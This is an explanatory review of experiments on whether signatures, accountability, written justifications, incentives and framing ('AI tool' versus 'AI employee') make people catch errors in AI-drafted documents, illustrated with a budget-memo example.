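Articles about signatures often mention a much more striking result from 2012. Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman reported that people were more honest when they signed a declaration at the top of a form, before filling it in, than at the bottom. The idea was that signing first made people think about honesty while they could still act on it. Government agencies adopted the practice, which cost almost nothing.

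The most persuasive part was a field experiment with a car insurer. Customers reported their odometer readings, and those who drove more could expect to pay more. Customers who signed at the top of the form appeared to have driven about 10% further than those who signed at the bottom, apparently because fewer under-reported.

In 2020 the same five researchers and two others reported that they could not replicate the finding. Signing first made no difference to honesty in five experiments that tested the idea in somewhat different ways, with 4,559 participants in total, or in a direct repeat of one of the original laboratory experiments, with 1,235. They also noticed that the two groups of insurance customers had very different odometer readings before the experiment began, which shouldn't happen with random assignment.

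In August 2021, researchers who write the blog Data Colada presented strong evidence that somebody had fabricated the insurance data. Real drivers' annual mileages cluster around typical values, with a few people driving much further. In these data, all mileages from zero to 50,000 were about equally common, and none was higher. The journal retracted the paper that September. In 2023, the same bloggers reported signs of tampering in one of the laboratory experiments. Ariely and Gino have both denied falsifying data.

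The 2012 paper is not reliable evidence that signatures work. Even if its data were sound, it would be weak evidence that signing makes people check AI drafts more carefully, because its main claim was about where people sign, and it studied honesty about facts they already knew. A driver reporting mileage can read the odometer, but a manager who signs an AI-drafted memo may honestly believe a travel figure she has never looked up. For the same reasons, the failed replication shows only that moving a signature from the bottom of a form to the top doesn't make people more honest, not that signatures are useless.

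### Being named and being checked

In both audits and peer review, the people whose opinion mattered most to the signer already knew who had done the work. The firm, the client's audit committee and the regulator all knew who an unnamed audit partner was. The editor knew who an anonymous reviewer was, read the report and decided whether to ask that person again. The studies therefore measured the effect of revealing a name to more people when the signer was already answerable to a knowledgeable reader. They didn't compare such signers with people who could do the work badly and never hear about it.

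The foreclosure signers had the opposite arrangement. Their names stood on documents in court files, but hardly anyone compared those documents with the loan records. A rough formula helps to separate the two:

chance of having to answer for an error = (chance that someone finds it) × (chance that they trace it to the signer)

A name mainly affects whether an error, once found, can be traced to a person. Suppose recipients find 5% of the errors in a department's memos and can trace half of those to a particular person. The chance that an error is both found and traced is 2.5%. Putting a name on every memo raises this to 5%, so 19 errors in 20 still have no consequences for the signer. If the department instead adds no names but has someone check memos closely enough to find half of the errors, the chance rises to 25%.

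Most office email already has the sender's name on it, so requiring people to sign their AI drafts would barely change the second part of the formula. The first part would change if a finance director picked three figures from each memo and asked where they came from.

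## Accountability and automated advice: experiments in flight simulators and after

If the finance director asks where three figures in a memo came from, the manager might start checking her figures, or she might only get better at making excuses. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed psychology experiments on this kind of pressure and found that having to justify a judgement can weaken a person's biases, strengthen them or make no difference.

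Accountability is most likely to make people think harder if they learn about it before they form an opinion, don't know what the audience thinks, and believe that the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy and has a legitimate reason to ask. It also helps if the audience will judge how they reached a conclusion rather than the conclusion itself. Few real arrangements meet all these conditions. *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable* (Beck, 2017) quotes Tetlock as saying that "most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice."

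### Before and after taking a position

In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (1989), Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger asked 325 people about four political issues, including the death penalty and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Most expected to explain their opinions to another participant in a recorded conversation. The researchers described this partner as liberal to one group and as conservative to another, and told a third group nothing about the partner's views. Some participants wrote down their thoughts before stating a position, and others afterwards.

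The researchers then scored the thoughts for complexity. They gave a 1 to a participant who called capital punishment barbaric and couldn't understand why anyone disagreed, and a 3 to one who thought some crimes deserved it but worried about executing an innocent person.

Participants who knew their partner's politics shifted their own opinions towards their partner's. Those who didn't know, and hadn't yet taken a position, considered more sides of the issue. People who had already taken a position mostly defended it, which the researchers call defensive bolstering. The researchers had all the accountable participants sign their names, to make them feel more accountable, so signing can't explain why some of them thought more carefully than others.

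The best time for the budget manager to learn that the director will ask questions is before she opens the AI draft. If he first asks after she has sent it, she may defend what she sent, insisting that last year's travel figure was a sensible estimate. Fear can make this defensiveness worse. Tetlock and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which decision makers were most likely to put more money into a failing policy when they had insecure jobs and answered to a sceptical board.

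### What the audience knows and wants

Conformity is a risk in most offices. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) points out that the audience in real life is often a familiar one, such as a manager. If a budget manager knows that her director wants flat travel spending, and the AI draft wrongly shows it, she has little reason to check the figure. Conformity would do less harm if the main thing she knew about him was that he hated wrong figures. He can also leave her unsure which figures he will ask about.

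She also has to believe that the director would recognise a bad answer. If he has never seen the travel accounts, he can't tell a checked figure from a confident guess, so she only needs to sound sure.

Legitimacy matters because people can refuse to cooperate with an audience they don't accept. Beck quotes a warning from Tetlock's work that such people may argue their own views harder or disengage from the task. The manager might accept the director's questions but resent a program that times how long she spends on each page.

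### Judging the check or the result

Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, distinguish between holding people accountable for how they work and for what they achieve. Under process accountability, the manager would have to explain how she checked the travel figure, while under outcome accountability it would matter only whether the figure was right.

Process accountability has generally worked better than outcome accountability in experiments. It led people to search for information more thoroughly, estimate probabilities better and be less inclined to keep putting money into losing investments. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency* describes a test in which Pitesa and Thau had participants make simulated investments on someone else's behalf. Those who expected to explain the likely outcome more often made risky choices that could profit themselves at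 the other person's expense. Expecting to explain the decision process had the opposite effect.

When the AI tool is usually right, outcomes are also a poor guide to how carefully someone checked its drafts. If 2 drafts in 100 contain an error, a manager who never reads them still sends 98 memos without errors, and the director may not notice the errors in the other two.

But process accountability can turn into an empty ritual, as Tetlock and Mellers warn in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter on intelligence analysts. Patil and colleagues suggest one reason experiments may make process accountability look better than it is. Participants usually didn't know which procedures their evaluators would approve of, so they had to work out what they could defend. An office checklist removes that uncertainty. The manager can tick "figures verified" without opening a file,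 but she will struggle to say which line of the accounts a figure came from unless she has looked.

Pressure can also change which mistakes people make without improving their ability to tell true from false. Tetlock and Mellers describe three forecasters who are equally good at judging which countries are building nuclear weapons but differ in how many false alarms they will accept. Similarly, a manager terrified of missing an error might flag half the memo, which would raise her recall and lower her precision.

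Some experiments find no benefit from accountability. In *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias*, neither process nor outcome accountability significantly improved people's moral judgements. The same article cites a meta-analysis of performance ratings, in which the effect of accountability depended partly on whether researchers identified the raters, which is all a signature does on its own, or made them justify their ratings.

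### A monitor that was usually right

Linda Skitka, one of Tetlock's co-authors on the 1989 experiment, later worked with Kathleen Mosier, a researcher at NASA's Ames centre, to study how people use automated advice. Skitka's *Automation* describes a test in which 80 students operated a simplified flight simulator. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button when they passed points on a map, and pressed another when a gauge went into the red. Half of them also had an automated monitor that announced these events and told them what to do.

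The monitor gave the right instruction for 88 of the session's 100 events, a wrong instruction for six and no alert for the other six. The researchers warned students that the monitor could fail but told them that the gauges and map were always accurate, so anyone who checked those could catch every failure.

An omission error meant missing an event because the monitor hadn't announced it. Students with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18 of the same six. A commission error meant following a wrong instruction that the instruments contradicted. Students averaged 3.92 commission errors out of a possible six, and nearly a quarter made all six.

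Even so, students with the monitor did better overall. The middle row of this table comes from subtracting one of Skitka's averages from another.

| Events | Correct with monitor | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the monitor got right | 83.0 (94%) | 71.9 (82%) |
| 12 that it missed or got wrong | 5.6 (47%) | 11.8 (99%) |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The monitor improved performance by 12.7 percentage points on events it got right and reduced it by 51.6 points on the others. If *f* is the share of events that it gets wrong, the monitor helps overall when

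0.127(1 − *f*) > 0.516*f*, that is, when *f* < 20%.

This assumes that people wouldn't become more careful as failures became more common, which they might. It also treats every error as equally serious. Still, an AI drafting tool could similarly reduce the total number of errors in a department's memos while making signers worse at catching the ones that remain.

The monitor announced 94% of events, but students estimated that it announced only about 81%. They often followed it even though they underestimated its reliability, so too much faith in it doesn't seem to explain the errors.

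### Adding a second person

In Skitka's next study, 144 students did a shorter version of the task, 48 of them alone and the rest in pairs. The second student in each pair shared responsibility for watching the instruments but also had to solve multiplication problems, which imitated a co-pilot's other work. The pairs didn't make significantly fewer errors of either kind than students working alone.

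The study also varied what participants were told about checking. One group was told they could verify the monitor's instructions against the instruments, and a second was told they must. A third group was also told they must, and learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of all participants also saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction.

| Training | Commission errors out of six |
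|---|---|
| Could verify | 3.84 |
| Must verify | 3.31 |
| Must verify, and learned about the two errors | 2.59 |

Only the group that learned about the errors did significantly better than the others. The "Verify" prompt made no difference, and nothing Skitka tried reduced omission errors.

These results are discouraging for employers who simply instruct staff to check AI output. A second signature might not help much either, especially if each person expects the other to read the draft closely. Omissions may be particularly hard to catch in a memo, because if the AI tool leaves out a cost, nothing on the page prompts the manager to look for it.

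### Answering for accuracy or for speed

Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick (2000) tested whether accountability would reduce these errors. They made some participants in a flight simulation accountable for their overall performance and others for the accuracy of their decisions. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) report in *Check the box!* that both kinds of accountability reduced automation bias and that participants also verified the system's recommendations more. Making participants accountable for how quickly they responded or how well they followed the moving target didn't bring the same improvement.

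Participants seem to have put their effort where they expected questions. Following the target already took up most of their attention, so being accountable for it gave them no extra reason to check the gauges. An office could easily make the same mistake if its director mainly complains about late memos, because the manager may respond by signing them faster.

Accuracy and overall performance are outcomes, so this result seems to conflict with the experiments in which process accountability did better. But the simulator's instruments were always right, so a student who checked them was unlikely to make a mistake. Checking last year's travel spending is similar if the accounts are reliable. A forecast of next year's air fares can be wrong however carefully she prepares it, so the director would learn more by asking how she arrived at it.

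The experiments also took place under unusually close supervision. Wilkins notes that in earlier studies a researcher was present as an authority figure, whereas most people sign documents without anyone watching. Wilkins tested whether accountability still works without an authority figure present by having 40 people play a computer simulation. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed significantly on three of eleven measures, including their scores in the game. But they didn't differ significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions, and the study didn't measure whether they caught errors.

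### Pilots who felt accountable

Mosier and Skitka's programme also tested professional pilots in simulated flights where they could make both kinds of error. Imposing accountability on the pilots had no significant effect on their performance. However, those who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation double-checked it more often than the others and were less likely to make errors. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, similarly found less automation bias among participants who saw themselves as accountable.

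The finding about feelings is only a correlation, because the researchers could choose which pilots to hold accountable but not which pilots would feel accountable. Conscientious pilots may feel accountable and also double-check everything, without the feeling causing the checking. Careful checking could even have made pilots more willing to describe themselves as accountable. The researchers also made this comparison after the fact, which increases the risk of a chance result.

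The same problem affects a finding from Skitka's first study. Students who agreed that the monitor let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. But they answered that question after the task, so some may have agreed in order to explain their own inattention.

Like the audit partners, professional pilots may already have been accountable enough that a researcher's request added little. Students in a laboratory have much less at stake. An office worker checking a routine memo is probably somewhere in between.

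If feeling accountable does cause people to check, employers would need to know how to produce that feeling. *Psychological pathways to responsible generative AI decision-making among teachers* argues that people feel less answerable when they can say that "the model suggested it" or that no policy specifies who should check. Naming the person responsible for each check might therefore help, though the pilots' results suggest that imposing accountability isn't always enough.

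When the pilots explained their decisions, they tended to remember cues that they had expected to see but that hadn't been there. A manager who says she found the travel figure in the accounts may sincerely believe it even if she didn't, so the director should ask her to open the file.

### Combat targets and job applicants

*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a simulated combat task in which 52 students had to identify targets with advice from an automated aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those held accountable.

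The study had four combinations of accountability and reliability, so each probably had only about 13 students, too few to measure the benefit precisely. Its tools also made far more errors than one that gets 2 memos in 100 wrong. Someone whose tool fails 40% of the time is constantly reminded to check. Accountability may improve checking less when a manager has just read 30 correct drafts in a row.

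Kupfer and colleagues ran an experiment that more closely resembles signing a draft. Participants selected job applicants using an AI dashboard that summarised each applicant's suitability. One group read general information about the system, another read that it could make errors, and a third read that they were responsible for the decision. The researchers measured how thoroughly participants verified the AI's recommendations and how suitable their chosen applicants were.

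Participants who read about possible errors verified more and thought they had made better decisions. Those who read about their responsibility didn't verify more than those who read general information, which surprised the researchers. Across the experiment, people who verified more also chose more suitable applicants, though this may be because more capable participants did both.

Kupfer and colleagues distinguish accountability from responsibility, which they describe as a duty to carry out a task. Their notice reminded people of that duty, and a signature line on an AI draft may do only that. In Liu and Wu's trial, physicians who read that they bore full responsibility also did about as well as the control group. Later experiments with AI-written business text tested what happens when people must justify their checking.

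Telling people how a system fails worked better, both here and in Skitka's study of pairs. For the budget manager, a useful warning might be "This tool sometimes copies figures from last year's file." She would learn where to look, which she wouldn't from "You are responsible for this text." She should see the warning before she reads the draft, while she can still change her mind about whether it is good enough to send.

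## Having to justify the check: experiments with AI-written business text

The finance director could ask the budget manager to explain in writing why she approved a memo. That demands more of her than a notice saying she is responsible for the text. In Kupfer and colleagues' hiring experiment, a notice of responsibility didn't make people check more.

Nobody seems to have published a trial that randomly assigns people to sign an AI draft as its author and counts the errors they leave in it. Wiles and colleagues' experiment with managers varied the label on the drafting tool, not the signature. But several experiments required people to justify their decisions about AI text, and others made corrections more laborious, paid people for accuracy or flagged doubtful passages.

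### Four posts for a clothing shop

Le and Kunz ran six experiments with 1,370 participants in total. In Study 1A, about 200 people played employees of a marketing agency who had to approve AI-written social media posts for Funky Style, a fictional clothing shop. They knew the shop's opening hours, that it offered click-and-collect, and that shipping was free on orders over $50.

One group read that they had to verify everything thoroughly, submit the posts to their manager and justify their decisions before anything went to the client. The other group read that they only had to do a basic check and that no manager would review the posts. Everyone then accepted or rejected the same four posts. Two were accurate, but the third claimed that the shop was open 24 hours a day, and the fourth promised free shipping on all orders.

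Participants learned about the manager's review before they saw the posts, which is one of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions for accountability to help. But the first group had a stricter instruction as well as a manager to answer to, so even a large difference between the groups wouldn't show which of the two mattered.

Participants who felt less accountable scored higher on a measure of complacency, which Le and Kunz define as intentionally neglecting to check AI output. Each extra point of complacency was associated with about 75% higher odds of accepting the 24-hour post and 60% higher odds of accepting the free-shipping post. Complacency was not significantly associated with accepting the two accurate posts. Le and Kunz conclude that low accountability makes people complacent, and that complacent people are more likely to accept false text.

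Apart from this route through complacency, felt accountability had no significant direct relationship with accepting either false post. That doesn't refute their explanation, because accountability could work entirely by making people less complacent. But to see whether people who felt less accountable accepted more false posts overall, we have to add the direct and indirect effects. In log-odds per point of lower accountability, this gives roughly

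- 24-hour post: 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.17
- free-shipping post: −0.28 + 0.14 = −0.14

A positive total means people who felt less accountable accepted the false post more often. The totals are approximate because effects in this kind of regression don't add exactly. The two totals are small and have opposite signs, so Study 1A provides little evidence that people who felt accountable caught more errors.

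### Being held accountable and feeling accountable

A more basic problem is that Le and Kunz randomly assigned participants to two groups but didn't use the assignment in their analysis. Their predictor was each participant's own rating of how accountable they felt. They don't report what share of each group accepted the false posts, which would have been the simplest test of the accountability prediction.

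The instructions could explain a difference between the two assigned groups, but not a link between how accountable people said they felt and how much they checked. As with Mosier and Skitka's pilots, conscientious people may feel more accountable and also check more.

In Study 1A, the instructions barely changed how accountable people felt. The average rating was 6.07 in the group that answered to a manager and 5.63 in the other group. The last column of this table shows how much of the variation in these ratings came from the assigned group, estimated from the published averages and standard deviations.

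| Study | Mistake in the AI text | Gap in felt accountability | Variation due to assigned group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Wrong opening hours and shipping terms | 0.44 points | 4% |
| 1B | Invented praise in a customer feedback report | 1.16 | 20% |
| 2 | Wrong terms for a car deal | 2.76 | 46% |
| 3 | Missing charger left out of a refund report | 0.88 | 10% |
| 4 | Doctor's break left out of a clinic schedule | 2.38 | 40% |
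| 5 | Wrong cause of a fault in a warranty letter | 0.82 | 11% |

In every study, then, most of the variation in the predictor came from differences between people who had read the same instructions about accountability.

Even if all the relationships were causal, the effects would be modest. In Study 1A, raising felt accountability by 0.44 points would reduce acceptance of the 24-hour post, through lower complacency, from 50% to about 48%. In Study 2, where the instructions changed people's feelings most, acceptance would fall from 50% to about 43% by the same calculation. A seven-point drop might be worth having if it takes only an instruction, but people would still accept most of the false emails they would have accepted without it.

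### Workload, teams and outcomes

Study 1B repeated the design with 160 people who worked in retail and found a similar pattern. Study 2 also measured overreliance, or excessive faith in the AI's expertise. People who felt less accountable were more complacent but didn't rely on the AI significantly more. Kunz and Le therefore say in a summary for practitioners that overconfidence in AI isn't the main cause of complacency. However, the difference between the indirect effects through complacency and through overreliance wasn't quite significant.

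For Studies 3 to 5, the article reports how willing people said they were to oversee AI output, or how prone they were to trust it when it was wrong, but not how many people approved the flawed text.

Study 3 varied the workload, and participants who felt less accountable were more complacent mainly when they had a complicated refund procedure to follow and several other urgent tasks. That seems plausible, since busy people in the foreclosure offices signed many documents without reading them. But this result has the same weakness as the others, because it concerns how accountable people felt.

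In Study 4, more complacent people were less willing to oversee the AI's work if they shared the job with a team, but not if they worked alone. Le and Kunz suspect that people in teams expect somebody else to catch mistakes. However, the team group also read that errors could disrupt everyone's work, while the others read that errors would have little impact. Either difference could explain the result.

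Study 5 compared holding people accountable for following company procedures with holding them accountable for results such as customer satisfaction. Complacent people were more prone to accept errors when they were accountable for procedure, but not when they were accountable for results. Kunz and Le therefore advise employers to hold staff accountable for results.

This seems to contradict the earlier experiments in which process accountability worked better. This may be partly because "process" here meant following the company's claim review procedures regardless of the outcome, which is closer to ticking a checklist than to explaining how one checked a particular figure.

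The advice also goes beyond what Study 5 found. Le and Kunz did assign this kind of accountability at random and use the assignment in their analysis. At an average level of complacency, people who answered for outcomes were slightly more prone to accept errors than those who answered for procedure, but the difference was well within chance. Outcome accountability may help the most complacent employees, but the study doesn't show that it reduces errors overall.

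### A reason for every decision

Better evidence on written justification comes from a university data science course. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) had students write a short research proposal, then gave each of them eight AI suggestions for improving it, four sound and four with planted flaws. One flawed suggestion offered a made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references, and another recommended irrelevant data.

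In the main comparison, 129 students accepted or rejected each suggestion separately. About half, chosen at random, also had to write a brief reason for every decision.

| Suggestions accepted | No reason required | Reason required |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 65% | 41% |
| Sound | 81% | 86% |

Tao and colleagues compared randomised groups, so the drop in flawed suggestions accepted is good evidence that the requirement worked. Students accepted at least as many of the sound suggestions, so they didn't simply become more negative. If we treat each rejection as a flagged error, recall rose from 0.35 to 0.59, precision from 0.65 to 0.81, and the F1 score from about 0.45 to 0.68.

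The reasons students gave were often poor. When they accepted a flawed suggestion, they most often gave a vague endorsement such as "it's reasonable". One justified accepting the dubious theory with "extra evidence always nice". Some students dismissed every flawed suggestion with the same phrase, "Not really necessary", which doesn't show that they had noticed what was wrong. But students who rejected the suggestion that contained faulty logic usually identified the flaw.

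It isn't clear why such thin explanations helped, but some of the benefit may have come from slowing down. Among students who didn't accept every suggestion, the median time spent deciding was about five minutes when they had to give reasons and about two minutes when they didn't, though typing took up some of the extra time. Students who had to give reasons were also less likely to accept all eight suggestions (16% versus 31%), but this difference wasn't quite statistically significant.

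Fear of answering for a bad decision probably wasn't the main cause. Students expected a class discussion afterwards, but they responded anonymously, so nobody could trace a weak reason back to its writer. Having to write down a reason may therefore improve checking even when the writer faces few consequences. An employer could ask for written reasons and also question staff about some of them, but Tao and colleagues didn't test that combination.

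The budget manager would have a harder job than these students. They had just submitted the proposals that the AI suggested changes to, so they had a good idea of what the text was meant to say, whereas she starts from a draft she didn't write. Half of the suggestions the students received were also flawed, but if her tool is usually right, she may soon start writing "figures look fine" out of habit.

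### When only corrections take effort

The students had to give a reason whether they accepted or rejected a suggestion. In most offices, approving an AI draft takes no effort, while correcting it means finding out what it should have said. In an experiment with 2,784 people, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested how this imbalance affects checking.

Participants saw ten tables from companies' greenhouse gas reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and had to say whether the figure was correct. Half also had to type in the right value whenever they marked a figure as wrong. The researchers scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

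People who had to type a correction made fewer corrections. They missed more wrong figures but also changed fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the other group, but this difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other factors. For a finance director who has to act on the figures, the harm from missing more errors still outweighs the benefit of making fewer false corrections.

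An office could create the same problem by making staff log every change to an AI draft but not every approval. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge whether the AI's output is right and another correct the errors the first group flags. That would remove the first group's reason to overlook errors, but it needs more people. Asking for a short reason for both changes and approvals, as Tao and colleagues did, might be cheaper.

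Participants spotted 82% of the figures with a typing error or made-up value and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. The old travel figure in the budget memo is a wrong-year error, so it should be relatively easy to find. However, these participants had the source table on the same screen, while the manager has to open the accounts.

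Beck and colleagues also made the AI's first three figures either all right or all wrong. This made no meaningful difference to how well people judged the next seven. But three correct figures are a short record, so the result is weak evidence of how a manager who has used the same tool for months would judge its output.

Attitudes to AI mattered more than anything the researchers varied. Among the participants who had completed a survey a week earlier, those with a less favourable view of AI missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, though they also raised more false alarms. The researchers only measured these attitudes, so changing somebody's opinion of AI might not have the same effect.

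### Paying people to be right

Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a £0.75 bonus for finishing among the most accurate 10%, but the bonus had no meaningful effect. It should have helped if people check too little because errors have no consequences for them.

The bonus was a weak incentive. It averaged only 7.5 pence per person, on top of £1.95 for the task, and anyone who didn't expect to reach the top tenth had no financial reason to try harder. The researchers also suspect that participants were already doing their best on a difficult task.

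Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, used a more direct payment. Across five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked six questions about minor visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. They chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong. Participants could decline to answer, and in three experiments some gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

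In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, much as a finished draft does. The "wrong" column below is 100% minus the other two columns.

| Group | Correct | Declined to answer | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 27% | 35% | 38% |
| No AI, money at stake | 27% | 39% | 34% |
| AI advice, no money at stake | 7% | 1% | 92% |
| AI advice, money at stake | 14% | 7% | 79% |

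Financial incentives doubled the share of correct answers among people who saw the AI's advice, but they still did much worse than people without it and rarely admitted that they didn't know. Under the payment rule, the average participant with AI advice would have lost about 39 cents over the six questions, compared with 4 cents for somebody without it and nothing for somebody who declined every question.

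When participants could choose whether to ask the AI, having money at stake made them ask slightly less often, for example 4.5 times out of six rather than 5.3. In one experiment, among participants with no money at stake, average confidence was 30 out of 100 for those who had no AI and 76 for those who could consult it. A penalty for errors can't do much to get people to correct a wrong answer they feel sure of.

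These experiments probably exaggerate how badly people would handle an ordinary AI draft. The questions were obscure, and participants had no particular reason to expect that the advice would nearly always be wrong. The stakes were also small, and nobody had to explain an answer to a colleague. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that people will stop deferring to AI as soon as they have something to lose from errors.

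In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave found a similar pattern with reasoning puzzles, where they secretly controlled whether the AI's answers were accurate. In an experiment with 450 people, half could earn a 20-cent bonus and learned immediately whether each answer was right. The bonus and feedback together raised the share of faulty advice that people rejected from 20% to 42%, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*.

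The same participants got both the money and the feedback, so we can't tell which mattered more. The feedback may well have been important, because participants learned of every mistake immediately. Most signers don't get feedback like that. If the budget manager's travel figure is wrong, she may not find out until August, if at all.

### Showing people where to look

People with an incentive to check a draft still have to find the errors themselves. In an early field experiment at the consulting firm Accenture, research staff used a tool that highlighted possible errors and omissions in AI-written text. The highlights improved accuracy without significantly increasing the time the work took, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*.

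A manager who trusts the tool's highlights might skim everything else, much as students in Skitka's flight simulator often missed events that the automated monitor didn't announce. The tool would then help the manager catch the errors it detects but make the remaining ones harder to find. An employer could measure this by planting errors in passages that the tool doesn't highlight.

Another option is to ask people about the AI's plan before they review its draft. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this with 214 people who used AI for writing tasks. The AI produced both a plan and a draft, and some participants had to answer short questions about the plan first. Questions about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to mental effort.

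Other participants considered questions about what would happen if an important step in the plan changed. People thought these questions were more helpful than questions about assumptions, but they worked less well. Asking both kinds didn't seem to work better than asking about assumptions alone, and may have worked worse. An office that chooses its prompts by surveying staff could therefore pick the wrong ones, or too many.

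For the budget memo, one good question might be "Which year's accounts did the tool use for travel?"

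## The same draft from an AI tool or an "AI employee": how managers reviewed it

How carefully the budget manager checks a memo may also depend on whose work she thinks it is. If she asked an AI tool for the draft, it is in some sense her own work. But some companies now give AI agents, programs that can carry out tasks as well as answer questions, a name, a job title and a boss. A memo from such an agent seems to be the work of a team member she supervises. Wiles and colleagues, from Boston University and the consulting firm BCG, tested whether presenting AI as an employee rather than a tool changes how many errors managers catch.

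The researchers first surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in HR and finance. Of these, 31% said their company's leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their company lists AI agents on its organisation or workflow charts. The participants came from a research firm's network of professionals, so the percentages may not hold for companies in general.

Wiles and colleagues imagine an agent called Heath Ledger that handles a finance department's invoices. It matches each invoice to an order and drafts a memo recommending whether to pay, but a manager has to approve the payment. The same software could run as an ordinary tool, but here it is an "AI employee" because the company has given it a role of its own.

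### Three descriptions of the same documents

About a week after the survey, 857 of the managers came back for the experiment. The researchers excluded 44 who failed an attention check, which left 813. HR managers reviewed job descriptions and finance managers reviewed budget documents. Each manager had 20 minutes to review five documents with planted errors. The researchers gave each manager one of three accounts, chosen at random, of where the documents came from.

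The first group of finance managers read that "you used an AI tool" to draft the budgets. The second group read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them and appeared on their department's organisation chart. The third group read that the drafts came from a human employee called Alex, who also reported to them.

When the AI is described as a tool, the manager produces the draft with its help, much as she would with a spreadsheet, so a mistake in it is her own. When the AI is described as an employee, ALEX-3 produces the draft and she supervises, so she can more easily attribute a mistake to ALEX-3. In *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Dunham (2026) quotes Wiles as saying that people who started calling their spreadsheet Steve might eventually be convinced that "Steve made a mistake".

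The accounts also differed in how long the AI had been in use. Managers in the first group had "recently started using" their tool, while ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months. A sensible manager might check a new tool more closely than an assistant she has worked with for six months, regardless of who counts as the author.

Afterwards, only 76% of managers in the AI tool group correctly identified who or what had drafted the documents, compared with about 89% in the AI employee group. Managers who missed the description of the drafter can't have responded to it, so the experiment may understate its effect.

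### No difference across the whole sample

Among all the managers, the "AI employee" description had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome. The last two columns of this table show the AI tool group's average plus each estimated effect.

| All managers | AI tool | AI employee | Human employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Share of errors caught (recall) | 41% | 41% | 41% |
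| Asked for another review when it could cost them | 46% | 48% | 45% |
| Responsibility assigned to themselves | 59% | 58% | 56% |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI | 14% | 17% | 0% |

The F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, come from the 713 managers who submitted reviewed documents. The published standard error implies a 95% confidence interval for the effect of the "AI employee" description from about 4 points lower to about 3 points higher on a 100-point scale. A large average effect is therefore unlikely.

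The comparison between the AI tool and the human employee is also interesting for the question of signing. Managers took 59% of the responsibility for drafts they had supposedly made with a tool, and 56% for drafts by a subordinate, a difference well within chance. So describing a draft as the manager's own work may not have made her feel much more responsible for it. (Feeling that a text is one's own is a separate matter, which the AI ghostwriter experiments measured.)

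### Companies that list AI agents on their charts

The picture was different among managers whose companies already had AI agents on their organisation or workflow charts.

| Managers at these companies | AI tool | AI employee | Human employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Share of errors caught (recall) | 37% | 30% | 42% |
| Asked for another review when it could cost them | 50% | 72% | 36% |
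| Responsibility assigned to themselves | 51% | 42% | 57% |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI | 19% | 27% | 0% |

If the budget memo had 10 errors, a manager at one of these companies would catch an average of 3.7 after reading that she had used a tool, and 3.0 after reading that ALEX-3 had written it.

At other companies, the "AI employee" description raised F1 by an insignificant 1.5 points. Those companies employed about 77% of the managers, which is why the fall of 6.9 points elsewhere disappears from the average:

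0.77 × 1.5 + 0.23 × (−6.9) = −0.4 points

Wiles and colleagues argue that the label matters only where managers find it credible. Managers whose companies list AI agents on the org chart may treat ALEX-3 as a colleague with its own duties, while those who have never seen an agent listed that way may treat it as a silly name for software.

### How far to trust the subgroup result

That explanation is plausible, but researchers can divide a sample in many ways, and some divisions will show an effect by luck. The split by organisation chart wasn't the main one that Wiles and colleagues had registered in advance. They also split the managers by daily AI use, whether they worked in technology, and company size. If none of these four characteristics mattered and the tests were independent, there would still be a 19% chance that at least one test looked significant at the 5% level.

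In fairness, they ran the other three splits to see whether something else explained the organisation chart result, and none produced the same pattern.

A common correction for testing several splits is to divide the 5% significance threshold by the number of splits, which gives 1.25% here. Based on the published standard errors, the difference between the two kinds of company has a p-value of about 0.4% for requests for another review, which is below the corrected threshold. The p-value is about 3% for F1, which meets only the uncorrected threshold, and about 6% for the responsibility managers assigned to themselves, which meets neither.

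The graphs in the March 2026 draft, which the researchers marked as preliminary, also make the results look more certain than they are. They show 90% confidence intervals, and the usual 95% intervals are about a fifth wider. By a rough calculation, the 95% interval runs from almost nothing to 13 points for the fall in F1, and from 8 to 36 points for the rise in review requests. The subgroup was small. If 23% of those who finished the experiment belonged to it, only about 60 managers in the subgroup saw each description.

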